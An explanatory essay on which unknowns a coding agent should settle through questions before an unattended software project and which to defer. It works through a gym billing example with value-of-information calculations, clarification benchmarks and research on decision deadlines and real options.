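# Which unknowns to settle before an autonomous software project starts, and which to leave until later

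## The kinds of unknown in a software request

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Besides replying with text as a chatbot does, it can look through files and change them, run commands and call other programs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, describes these abilities. A person gives the agent a request in ordinary language and gets back working code.

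The job has two stages. During intake, before any building starts, the agent reads the request, inspects the existing code and documents, and can ask the person questions. During execution, it writes code, runs it and fixes the errors, one piece at a time, usually with little or no human attention. A blocking question, one that stops work until someone answers it, causes a delay of a few minutes at intake, but may hold up the agent for the rest of the night if it arises at two in the morning during execution.

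Agents now do a good deal of work unattended. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

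Single runs can last much longer in elapsed time. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) let Codex work on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption, starting from an empty code repository, and it produced about 30,000 lines of code. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a first-person-shooter game that agents built over several days, in more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. But almost any coherent design tool or shooter would have counted as a success, and few businesses that order software would accept such a wide range of results. People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submit at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

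An unknown is anything a request leaves open that could change what the agent builds. Suppose the manager of a chain of gyms asks an agent on Friday to replace the chain's old billing script. The new one must charge members every month, let them cancel whenever they like, email them a receipt, bring the old member records across, and finish its nightly billing job in time. The agent has the old code and will work unattended for two days. This request contains at least five unknowns. Does a member who cancels in the middle of a month get a refund? Which payment provider (the company that charges the cards) does the existing code use? What wording should the receipt email have? May the agent overwrite the old member records? Will the nightly job finish in time?

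### Ambiguity and underspecification

Ambiguity is wording that allows more than one reading. "Cancel whenever they like" may mean that the membership ends immediately and the chain refunds the unused days, or only that the member will not pay for the next month. Underspecification is missing information that the work needs. The manager never mentioned a payment provider, and the agent cannot charge a card without one.

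Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), a benchmark from the company Scale AI. It contains 285 versions of long agent tasks with information deliberately removed. In their terms, an ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but potentially complete answer, while an underspecified request lacks critical information and can't be solved without it. This narrow definition of underspecification excludes the receipt email, because an agent can write a passable receipt with no guidance. The looser definition works better at intake, because an agent that has just read the request does not yet know which gaps are critical.

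Many unknowns fit both descriptions. "Bring the old member records across" could mean copying them or replacing them, and the agent also lacks a fact it needs, which is whether anyone still uses the originals. The difference mainly affects whether the agent notices the unknown. An agent that needs a missing item tends to discover the gap eventually, but a vague phrase already has a plausible reading that the agent can adopt without asking. Pu and colleagues observed that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, where deleting the detail entirely might have prompted a question.

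### Where the answer lies

Whether a question deserves a person's time depends first on who or what holds the answer.

A discoverable fact is an unknown that the agent can settle by reading code, files or documents, or by running a harmless command. The payment provider is one example. The old script must connect to a provider to charge anyone, so the provider's name will be in the code or in a settings file next to it. The code is a better source than the manager, who may never have known the name or may remember an earlier provider. Whether a fact is discoverable depends on what the agent can access. If the chain had kept its old code on a machine the agent could not reach, the agent would have to ask a person for the provider's name.

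A preference is an unknown that only the person can settle, because the answer is what that person wants. The chain's refund policy is an example. The agent might read in the old script that the chain has never given refunds, but the manager may have ordered a new service partly to change that. The old practice is still evidence, and it helps the agent make a better guess. If the agent also finds a membership contract with a refund clause among the chain's documents, most of the question becomes a discoverable fact.

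Some unknowns are settled by trying, because nobody can answer them until the agent has built or measured something. The running time of the nightly billing job is a typical case. The manager doesn't know how long the job will take. The agent can estimate the time from the number of members and the provider's usual response time, but it will know only after running a working version on realistic data.

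Whether the nightly job will finish in time depends on three unknowns. The number of members is a discoverable fact, and one database query will settle it. How long the job takes to charge them all has to be found by trial. The hour of the morning by which it must finish is a preference, or at least something that only the gym's staff know. Asking the manager whether the job will finish in time wastes a question, but asking by what hour it must finish gives the agent a deadline to test the job against later.

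### What an agent can do with an unknown

An agent can handle an unknown in four ways: look up the answer, ask now, adopt a permanent default, or leave the question until later.

A default is the answer the agent works with until a better one arrives. The agent can adopt a default for good, as when it picks a sensible wording for the receipt email and does not come back to it. A parked unknown also gets a default, but the agent deliberately leaves the question open and records it with a decision deadline. The deadline is the last moment at which someone or something can settle the unknown before an act that nobody can undo or that would take too much work to redo.

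For the nightly job, the agent might record its assumption that one pass over all the members fits between midnight and six. The record would also say to measure the pass on a full copy of the data as soon as the charging routine works, before writing the code for retries and failure reports, which depends on how the job divides up its work. At first, the code is the same whether the assumption is temporary or permanent, so only the record shows that the agent meant to check it. Without the record, nothing prompts the agent to return to the assumption, and a temporary default becomes permanent. If the default then turns out to be wrong, the result is rework, meaning work that the agent has to undo or repeat.

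How an agent should handle an unknown depends largely on where the answer lies. Agents should nearly always look up discoverable facts. If an unknown has to be settled by trying, the manager can only guess at the answer, so the agent leaves it until later unless a quick experiment is possible before the main work starts. For a preference, the agent can ask, adopt a default or leave the question until later. The choice depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting, weighed against the effort of getting it.

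### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Loosely worded requests caused trouble for software engineers long before there were agents. Nearly any sentence of ordinary English has more than one possible reading, so no specification can be free of ambiguity, and a tool that flagged every case would give its users too many warnings. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2006) separates harmful ambiguities, which it calls nocuous, from the rest. It counts an ambiguity as harmful only if readers actually interpret the text differently. Harm therefore depends on the readers as well as the text, and the same sentence can be safe in one company and cause expensive mistakes in another.

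The ambiguity in "Email them a receipt" is harmless because nobody will read it as one message addressed to the entire membership, though the grammar allows it. The ambiguity in "Cancel whenever they like" is more serious. The front-desk staff, who deal with the members, may think payment stops on the day of cancellation, while the bookkeeper may think it stops at the end of the month. Neither thinks of raising the question because each finds the sentence clear.

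When an agent builds the software, the readers who matter are the agent and the manager who made the request. This makes the test harder to apply than it was with a room full of engineers, whom a researcher could ask for their interpretations. A language model can produce a second reading of almost any phrase, so finding one is poor evidence that the ambiguity is harmful. The ambiguity does harm when the agent builds from one reading and the manager meant another, and the agent knows only its own reading. Without asking the manager, it can still check whether the two readings would lead to different software and consider whether people in the manager's position would plausibly disagree about which one is meant.

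Disagreement between readers also doesn't help identify missing information. Everyone who reads the gym's request will agree that it names no payment provider. Pu and colleagues use a similar test for such gaps, with repeated agent runs instead of human readers.

### The LHAW labels

Pu and colleagues began with tasks whose instructions were complete. A language model picked out the separate pieces of information in each instruction and removed one or two of them, and agents then attempted the shortened version several times. To classify what was missing, Pu and colleagues had gone through failures on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated software firm. They settled on four kinds of missing information:

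- Goal: what the agent should deliver, or what counts as finished. Their example is "Write the summary", with no reader or length.
- Constraint: the rules, limits and thresholds for the work, as in "Book a reasonable flight" without a budget.
- Input: the data, file, system or tool to use, as in "Use the latest dataset".
- Context: domain knowledge, business logic or jargon that the writer took for granted, as in "Send the report to the team", where the agent does not know which team.

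The other set of labels describes the effect of a gap, which Pu and colleagues determine from the runs. Each run ends in a terminal state, the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. If no run succeeds, the gap is outcome-critical. If at least one run succeeds but the runs end in different states, it is divergent. If all the runs end in the same successful state, it is benign, because the agents reliably worked out the missing piece. Suppose the gym wants to refund unused days but its request omits this. If only two of three runs build the refund, the gap is divergent.

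A label of this kind applies to a request and the agents that attempted it. A stronger agent may infer what a weaker one could not, and a divergent gap then becomes benign. The labels also come too late for intake, since no one can run a two-day project several times to find out which questions to ask before starting it. Intake has to rely on a prediction instead. The LHAW procedure includes a simple one, which it uses to choose what to remove. The language model rates each piece of information at 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and for guessability (could the agent infer it?). The priority of the piece is criticality × (1 − guessability). The payment provider is critical, but the agent can infer it from the old code, so its guessability is 1 and its priority is 0. A critical refund rule that the agent cannot infer has a priority of 1.

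Later in the tests, the agents could question a simulated user, a language model given the deleted information, and doing so recovered much of the lost performance.

Pu and colleagues excluded one group of gaps from the benchmark, which they labelled "new task". In these cases, every run failed by the original standard but ended in the same state, and a language-model judge found that the agents had properly carried out the shortened request. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a valid request for all users when the age limits are removed. Excluding these cases makes sense in a benchmark, because a valid new task cannot be used to test whether an agent notices that something is missing. For the gym, however, this is the kind of gap to worry about. If every run assumes no refunds without telling the manager, each delivers a coherent billing service that passes its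 own tests, and the manager finds out only when a member complains.

### The gym's five unknowns

The effects in the table below are predictions of what would happen if the agent had to proceed without asking.

| Unknown | Where the answer lies | Missing information | Likely effect | At intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund after a mid-month cancellation | Preference | Context | Divergent; outcome-critical if the chain's rule is unusual | Ask now |
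| Payment provider in the existing code | Discoverable fact | Input | Benign | Look it up |
| Wording of the receipt email | Preference | Goal | Benign | Adopt a default for good |
| Overwriting old member records | Preference, after a look at the backups | Constraint | Divergent | Ask now |
| Nightly job finishing in time | Settled by trying, once the agent knows the hour | Constraint | Divergent | Park |

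The receipt email and the old records both involve preferences, but the email can wait, while the question about the records should be settled before the project starts. If the manager dislikes the email, someone can rewrite its few lines in a minute, before or after the service goes live. With the records, the agent can check whether a backup exists and whether other programs still read them, but these checks won't show whether the chain is willing to lose the originals. The reasons for keeping them may not be in any file, such as a quarrel with a former member or an audit due in spring.

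Refunds are the most debatable entry. The agent could instead postpone the question, set "no refund" as the default in a single place in the code, and let the manager change it before the first real charge. That works as long as the rule stays in that one place, but by Sunday the agent may also have written the cancellation page, the receipts and the monthly accounts on the assumption that members never get money back.

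## Weighing a question against its cost

Whether the agent should ask about refunds on Friday depends on how a few minutes of the manager's attention compare with the hours of rework that a wrong guess could cause by Sunday. The standard way to compare them is to estimate the value of information, a method that Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out in *Information Value Theory* in 1966.

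### The value of a perfect answer

*The Value of Information in War*, an essay that introduces Howard's theory, uses the example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain. Rain will ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Someone who knows only the odds should buy one. With a perfect forecast, they would buy one only if rain was coming, which happens one time in ten, so they would spend $2 on average instead of $20. The forecast is therefore worth $18.

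This difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Let a stand for an option, θ for a possible truth, and U(a, θ) for how well the option turns out if that is the truth. Then

EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the best average result of choosing without it. EVPI is an upper limit on what any real answer is worth, because no forecaster or manager can give better than perfect information. It is zero when no possible answer would change the decision. For example, nobody would pay $600 for an umbrella to protect a $500 suit, even in a downpour, so a forecast is worth nothing to someone deciding whether to buy one at that price.

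The refund rule is a similar case with two options. The agent can build a service that gives no refunds or one that refunds unused days. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the chain wants no refunds, and that switching from one version to the other would take six hours. Building "no refunds" then leads to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 hours of rework on average, and building refunds leads to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 hours. Without asking, the agent does best to build "no refunds". A perfect answer would save it the remaining 2.4 hours of expected rework, which is much more than the fifteen minutes the question takes the manager.

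### Asking now or deferring

In Howard's comparison the chooser either learns the answer first or acts without it. An agent on a two-day project can also start with a default and come back to the question later. Asking now costs c0. Deferring the question to a later time t costs, on average,

p · R(t) + (1 − q) · c(t)

where:

- p is the chance that the default is wrong.
- R(t) is the rework needed by time t if it is wrong.
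- q is the chance that the work itself settles the matter, so that nobody has to ask.
- c(t) is the cost of asking at time t.

The agent should ask now if c0 is smaller than this sum. R(t) depends on how much work rests on the answer and how hard that work is to undo, and it normally grows as the project goes on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose value as they are delayed.

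The formula assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes now or later. It also assumes that p and q are independent, meaning that the work is equally likely to settle the matter whether the default is right or wrong. This lets the agent estimate the two chances separately and use a single figure for rework. In real projects, p and q are often not independent, because a wrong default tends to produce a failing test or an odd total. The agent may then discover the error well before t, with less to redo, in which case p · R(t) overstates the expected rework from waiting.

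The agent must also return to the question while someone can still answer it and the mistake can still be repaired. A lost member record with no backup, for example, can't be recovered however many hours are spent on it. The formula counts everything in hours, so it treats an hour of the agent's rework the same as an hour of the manager's time. A business that values them differently can weight one of them before adding.

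Discoverable facts don't need this comparison, because the agent looks them up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) includes checking in the decision. It separates uncertainty about the user from uncertainty about the world, and the agent chooses between acting, asking and checking. Most earlier methods treat the source of the answer as already known.

### Two gym unknowns in numbers

The figures here are illustrative, and c0 is 0.25 hours, or fifteen minutes, in both cases.

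For the refund rule, take p = 0.4 and R = 6. Nothing in the work will reveal the chain's policy, so q = 0. Asking later would take an hour, because the agent would have to stop and reach a manager who has gone home, so c(t) = 1. Deferring the question adds 0.4 × 6 + 1 = 3.4 hours, so the agent should ask now.

For the receipt wording, take p = 0.5, R = 0.1, q = 0 and c(t) = 0.05. Rewriting the email takes six minutes, and the later question takes three because the manager will be looking over the finished service anyway. The expected time lost by deferring is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.10 hours, so the question should wait. The refund question is worth asking up front, even though the agent is less sure about the receipt.

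| Unknown and change | Asking now (hours) | Deferring (hours) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule, as above | 0.25 | 3.40 | Ask |
| Default almost certainly right (p = 0.01) | 0.25 | 1.06 | Ask |
| Later question costs nothing (c(t) = 0) | 0.25 | 2.40 | Ask |
| Rule kept in one place and reviewed on Monday (R = 0.3, c(t) = 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.17 | Wait |
| Agent must sit idle for four hours to get a reply (c0 = 4) | 4.00 | 3.40 | Wait |
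| Receipt wording, as above | 0.25 | 0.10 | Wait |
| Default certainly wrong (p = 1) | 0.25 | 0.15 | Wait |
| A lawyer must approve every new version (R = 2) | 0.25 | 1.05 | Ask |
| Question added to a message about refunds (c0 = 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.10 | Ask |

Changing p, R, q or c(t) alone would not reverse the decision to ask about refunds early. Even if the default were certain to be right, the later question would still take an hour, four times as long as the early one. More generally, if the agent is bound to ask eventually and asking will not get quicker, it may as well ask now. The decision changes only if getting an answer on Friday takes more than 3.4 hours, or if two of the other numbers fall together. Keeping the refund rule in one place in the code makes a wrong guess quick to repair, and raising the question at Monday's handover makes it quick to ask too.

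The agent could also adopt "no refunds" and never ask, even later. The average time lost is then p × 6 hours, assuming that someone eventually notices a mistake and has it fixed. This is less than the fifteen minutes a question takes only if p is below about 4%.

Asking about the receipt becomes worthwhile if R rises above 0.4 hours, c(t) rises above 0.2, or c0 falls below 0.1. The drop in c0 happens easily. If the agent is already writing to the manager about refunds, one more line about the receipt adds perhaps three minutes, so the question is worth including even though it didn't justify its own message. But a message with twenty such lines would take a long time to answer.

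### The rule in use

Software engineers had a version of this calculation before coding agents existed. *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture* (Letier, Stefan and Barr, 2014) presents a method for early decisions about what to build and how to structure it. Architects first describe how unsure they are about each design's effect on the goals of the people involved. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many possible futures from those estimates, and the architects shortlist designs by expected cost, benefit and risk. Before committing to one, they assess how much further information would be worth. The simulation makes the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) simple to compute. It is the average result of picking the best design in each future, minus the average result of the design that is best overall. If one design is best in nearly every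 future, more study is worth little, however uncertain the individual estimates are.

The method suits a team with weeks to spend on a large decision, but an agent at intake has minutes and must produce the probabilities itself. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and considers several questions, each with a fixed set of replies. For each question, it predicts the replies, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and calculates how much its best action would improve on average. It then subtracts a fixed cost from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no question is worth its cost.

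GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this procedure in four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from requests that had details removed. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. Dong and colleagues compared the procedure with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

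Two games show how the stakes affect when an agent stops asking questions. In an animal guessing game that deducted 0.05 points per question, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% confident. An agent that had to reach 90% confidence needed 17 questions to give the same answer. In a medical diagnosis game, the 90% agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, continued to the thirteenth question, and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

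Overall, the procedure did better than the alternatives when the penalty for each question was low or moderate, and worse when it was higher. For Gemini on the two guessing games, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 5.01, while the best alternative scored 3.65 after Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives' settings. For GPT-4.1 on the flights, with a penalty of 0.01, it scored 0.35 with about one and a half questions, while the best fixed number of questions scored 0.32 with three or more. When the penalty for Gemini was 0.10, the procedure scored 1.38 and a tuned confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the procedure scored −0.96 and an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

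The procedure asks only when the expected gain is greater than the cost, so with accurate probabilities it would do at least as well on average as an agent that asks nothing. It did worse, so the agent using it must have overestimated what it would learn. Part of the reason may be that it picks the highest of several rough estimates, and the highest is likely to be too high.

In these tasks the conversation ends when the agent acts, so the agent can't leave a question until later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the gym's situation. Its method, REVOIR, compares the estimated value of asking first with that of acting first and letting the user correct the result, and picks the higher. The test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user. When the user could correct a wrong answer,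 REVOIR used fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final. Every other method in that test used more.

On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried selecting questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, regardless of how the answers would be used. On the factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini and no chance of correction, this method was about as accurate as REVOIR but required 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

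Corrections in these experiments arrived one message after the mistake, when there was almost nothing to redo. The gym manager's correction on Monday would affect two days of work. REVOIR also evaluates questions only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because of the follow-up it leads to. For example, the answer to "Do all your gyms have the same cancellation policy?" doesn't change the code by itself, but a "no" leads to a second question whose answer does.

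*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to a narrower problem, filling in the fields of a command. An agent told to call "Alex from work" doesn't need to ask which Alex if only one of the two in its contacts has a work number. But if it is told to text Maya, who has a home and a work number, it needs to ask which to use. If the two numbers are equally likely, the agent's best guess is right half the time and an answer would make it certain, so EVPI is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The agent subtracts a penalty from a question's EVPI each time it returns to a field it has already asked about.

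This agent, using GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, got 59.7% of the commands completely right while asking 1.39 questions per task. The next best method got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. Raising the penalty for repetition from zero to its normal setting cut questions by 18–27% and barely affected accuracy, so most of the dropped questions were redundant. But the agent still asked about one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

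Suri and colleagues score a command as right or wrong, regardless of how much a mistake matters. Texting Maya at the wrong number counts the same as permanently deleting a file. For the gym, this would mean using one value of R for every unknown, and the receipt wording would rank above the refund rule because its p is higher.

### Waiting until a question becomes relevant

Some questions never need an answer. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues that an agent should act on what is already settled and ask only when a question starts to matter. It contrasts two designs. In the first, the agent learns what the person wants before it starts work and can't ask later, so it has to ask about everything that might matter beforehand. The second is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share the same goal but the assistant starts out unsure what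 it is (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). Asking is one of the assistant's possible actions, so it can mix questions with work in any order.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen robot that has to bake a pie. It doesn't know which filling the person wants, and the person is busy. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough and asks about the filling when the person is free. In another case, the apples may have worms. The robot doesn't know whether the person wants wormy apples in the trash or on the compost, and it asks only if it finds any.

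The gym's agent can also import the member records and connect to the payment provider while it waits for the manager's reply, because neither task depends on the refund rule. It might discover a new problem during this work, such as the provider not letting the new service charge members' saved cards. Someone would then have to decide whether to email the members or collect card details at the front desk, but only a test charge will show whether the problem exists.

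A question that never comes up causes neither an interruption nor any rework. If r is the chance that it comes up, the expected time lost by deferring it is r × (p · R(t) + (1 − q) · c(t)). For the saved cards, with r = 0.2, p = 0.5, R(t) = 0.4, q = 0 and c(t) = 0.6, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 hours, so the question can wait. If the problem were certain to come up, the question would be worth asking on Friday.

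Shah and colleagues demonstrated their argument in small simulated worlds where the person was within reach when the question came up. In an unattended project, the person may be harder to reach. If reaching the manager on Sunday took two hours, deferring the card question would add an average of 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44 hours, and the agent should ask on Friday what to do if the cards fail. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) show that an agent that learns its true objective only later should give up some progress on its current guess at that objective to keep its ability to do other things. In the gym's case, this means choosing designs that keep R(t) small.

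### Bad estimates and premature answers

An agent has trouble judging the chance that its default is wrong, because the default is usually the reading it found most plausible. Dong and colleagues compared the models' stated probabilities with how often they were right. The models were reasonably accurate about animals but less so about diseases, and interpreting a software request is surely more like diagnosing a disease from messy symptoms than identifying one of 100 animals. Suri and colleagues avoid estimating this chance by treating all possible values of a missing field as equally likely, which is rarely true of a business rule.

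More reasoning does not reliably help. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models asked for very few clarifications and accuracy rose little. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they had interpreted it.

Underestimating p matters most when R is large and c(t) is small. Suppose the agent plans to raise refunds at Monday's handover, so c(t) = 0.05, and is 98% sure that the chain gives none. The expected loss from deferring appears to be 0.02 × 6 + 0.05 = 0.17 hours, so the agent waits. If p is really 0.4, the expected loss is 2.45 hours. The same overconfidence about the receipt wording does no harm, because the agent should defer that question whatever the value of p.

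The formula also works only if the manager knows the answer. If the agent asks on Friday which columns the monthly accounts should have, a manager who has never seen them may pick some just to be helpful, then change them after seeing a real page. Suppose the agent's default has an even chance of being wrong, changing the layout takes an hour, and asking later takes 0.1 hours. Deferring then takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.60 hours on average, while asking now takes 0.25, so the agent should ask if the answer will be reliable. Let s be the chance that the early answer is wrong. A wrong answer leads to the same rework and another conversation, so asking now takes c0 + s × (R(t) + c(t)) hours on average. At s = 0.4 this is 0.25 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.69 hours, and the agent does better to build a first version and show it to the manager.

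For refunds, by contrast, asking now remains the better choice until s passes 0.45, so the question would be worth asking even if the answer were no more reliable than the agent's own default. The manager has presumably handled refund requests from members before, and seeing a cancellation page is unlikely to change the policy.

An agent that takes such guesses at face value can do worse than one that doesn't help at all. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines an assistant working with a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. In simulations, an assistant that allowed for this learning improved the results of most kinds of learner. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the rewards and made only occasional mistakes sometimes left the person worse off than having no assistant. For the monthly accounts, the agent can ask whether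 the manager is sure. If the manager hesitates, the agent can use the answer as a better default and keep the question open.

### Using rough numbers

Nobody can compute the exact value of a question in a real project. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) applies the same rule to whether an agent should consult a critic about its next step. In theory, the agent should do so whenever the expected improvement exceeds the cost. But the expected improvement is intractable to calculate, so the agent uses signs of ambiguity in its own reasoning as a stand-in.

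For many unknowns, a precise p is unnecessary. Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives a break-even point:

p* = (c0 − (1 − q) · c(t)) / R(t)

With refunds on the agenda for Monday's handover, p* is (0.25 − 0.05) / 6, or about 3%. The agent only has to judge whether it is more than 97% sure of a stranger's refund policy, not whether p is 0.2 or 0.6. An old script doesn't justify that much confidence. For the receipt wording, p* is 0.20 / 0.1 = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the agent can leave the question without estimating p.

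The ranking of the questions is more reliable than the individual values. If an agent estimates every p at half its true value, ranking the unknowns by p · R(t) still gives the same order, and a manager with time for only three questions gets the same three. Uneven errors can change the order, but p · R(t) is 2.4 hours for refunds and 0.05 hours for the receipt, so an agent would have to misjudge the ratio between them by a factor of almost 50 to reverse their order.

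Near the break-even point, it hardly matters whether the agent settles an unknown now or waits, provided the estimates are about right. An unknown with p = 0.2, R = 1, q = 0 and c(t) = 0.05 takes fifteen minutes either way. If p is really 0.3, waiting wastes six minutes. The same error of 0.1 wastes four hours on an unknown that could cause forty hours of rework, so an agent that doubts its estimate of p should first work out how large R(t) could get.

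## Reversibility and how much work rests on the answer

R(t), the rework caused by a wrong default, is large when many later tasks depend on the answer. If one of those tasks takes an irreversible action, rework can't repair the mistake.

Several parts of the gym's billing service depend on the refund rule, but they are all code, which the agent can rewrite. Only one task needs permission to overwrite the old member records, but overwriting them may take a few seconds, and if no backup exists, they can't be recovered. If the agent ranked questions only by the number of dependent tasks, it would put the records near the bottom of its list. If it ranked them only by reversibility, it would leave refunds until the end of the weekend.

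### Finding the decision deadline

An agent can work out a decision deadline from its own plan:

1. List the tasks in the order in which it will do them.
2. Mark every task whose result would change if the answer changed, including tasks that merely use the output of another marked task.
3. Find the first marked task that nobody can undo or that many later tasks build on.
4. Set the deadline just before that task.

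Suppose the agent's plan for the weekend looks like this.

| Task | Planned for | Refund rule changes it | Needs permission to overwrite | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the payment provider | Friday night | No | No | Yes |
| Copy member records into a new database | Saturday morning | No | No | Yes |
| Write and time the charging routine | Saturday morning | No | No | Yes |
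| Write the cancellation routine | Saturday afternoon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Build the cancellation page | Saturday night | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write the receipts | Sunday morning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write the monthly accounts | Sunday afternoon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwrite the old member records | Sunday evening | No | Yes | Only from a backup |
| Charge members for the first time | After Monday's handover | Yes | No | Only in part |

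The refund rule changes five of the nine tasks. The earliest is the cancellation routine, the code that works out what a departing member owes or is owed. The page, the receipts and the accounts all use its results, so the deadline for settling the rule is Saturday afternoon, just before the agent starts the routine. If the default is wrong, the rework might take one hour once the routine exists, three hours once the page does, four after the receipts and six after the accounts. After the first real charges, members will also have paid on terms the chain never intended, and the chain can refund them but can't take back the receipts it sent.

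The manager has gone home by Saturday afternoon, so the agent has to move the deadline up to Friday, the last time it can easily reach someone who knows the answer. It could instead reorder the plan and leave all the cancellation work until Sunday. That gains a day, but it helps only if someone will answer a message on Sunday morning.

For the old records, the marking is quick because only the overwrite depends on the answer. The deadline is Sunday evening, when again nobody is around, so the question belongs at intake if the agent plans to overwrite the records during the weekend. But the agent can easily move the overwrite to Monday and ask at the handover, because the new service runs on its own copy of the records and no other task needs the old ones gone. If the front desk signs up new members in the old database over the weekend, the agent will have to copy the records again on Monday.

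A working backup would make the overwrite reversible. The agent can test the backup by restoring it to a spare location and comparing the restored records with the current ones. Even if it works, it will only contain the records that existed when someone made it, so a copy from Friday won't include a member who joined on Sunday.

Marking the tasks takes some judgment. A program can list which parts of the code call the cancellation routine, but it will miss a sentence on the help page telling members that the chain gives no refunds, which depends on the rule just as much. Cai and Sullivan (2012), in *A Formal Model for Automated Software Modularity and Evolvability Analysis*, observe that software design has no sufficiently clear definition of what it means for one decision to depend on another, and they offer a mathematical one. The test in step 2, whether a different answer would change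 the task's result, is rougher but usable at intake.

### The case for deciding late

Delay also has advantages, and one way to value them comes from finance. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a known price. Options on things other than financial assets are called real options. Sullivan (1996), in *Software Design*, proposed applying options theory to design decisions by treating them as irreversible investments in software of uncertain value. Sullivan developed the idea with Chalasani, Jha and Sazawal in a 1999 book chapter, *Software Design as an Investment Activity*. Boehm and Sullivan (1999), in *Software Economics*, cite the chapter for the suggestion that one can sometimes calculate the value of a design's flexibility.

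Sullivan's talk *Business Value of Options in SW Products, Projects & Processes* gives the example of a company that can restructure a system for $1.6 million. If a customer wins a contract, demand will be high and the restructuring will bring in $3.3 million in a year. Otherwise it will bring in $1.1 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, and at a discount rate of 10% they are worth $3 million and $1 million today. Restructuring now gains $2 million − $1.6 million = $400,000 on average, so by a conventional analysis the company should do it.

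But suppose the company can wait a year and see whether the customer wins. The $1.6 million it would spend then is worth about $1.454 million today. If demand is high, the company invests and gains $1.546 million. If demand is low, it keeps its money. The average gain is $773,000, nearly twice the $400,000 from investing at once. Paying later accounts for about $145,000 of the difference, and the right not to invest accounts for the rest. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two outcomes were worth $4 million and nothing today, investing at once would still gain $400,000 on average, but waiting would gain $1.273 million.

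Waiting is better in this example because the information arrives by itself and the company loses nothing in the meantime. The nightly billing job is similar, since by Saturday the agent will have a charging routine it can time. The refund rule is different because the weekend's work brings no such information and makes the rule harder to change. Sullivan qualifies the case for waiting in the same way, using stock options. Someone with an option to buy a share that pays no dividends does best to wait until the last day. If the share does pay dividends, only shareholders receive them, which is a reason to buy earlier.

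This principle is hard to quantify. Boehm and Sullivan explain that standard option pricing avoids subjective forecasts by taking the risk from the market, which works only if some traded asset carries the same risk. No traded asset carries the risk in a gym manager's opinion about refunds. Sullivan concedes that the method needs experts' subjective judgments of risk and can become intractable for large systems. Martha Amram, who co-wrote an introduction to real options that Boehm and Sullivan recommend, went further in an article titled *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation* (Amram, 2004). An agent at intake can get by with a simpler comparison between the cost of asking now and the cost of deferring.

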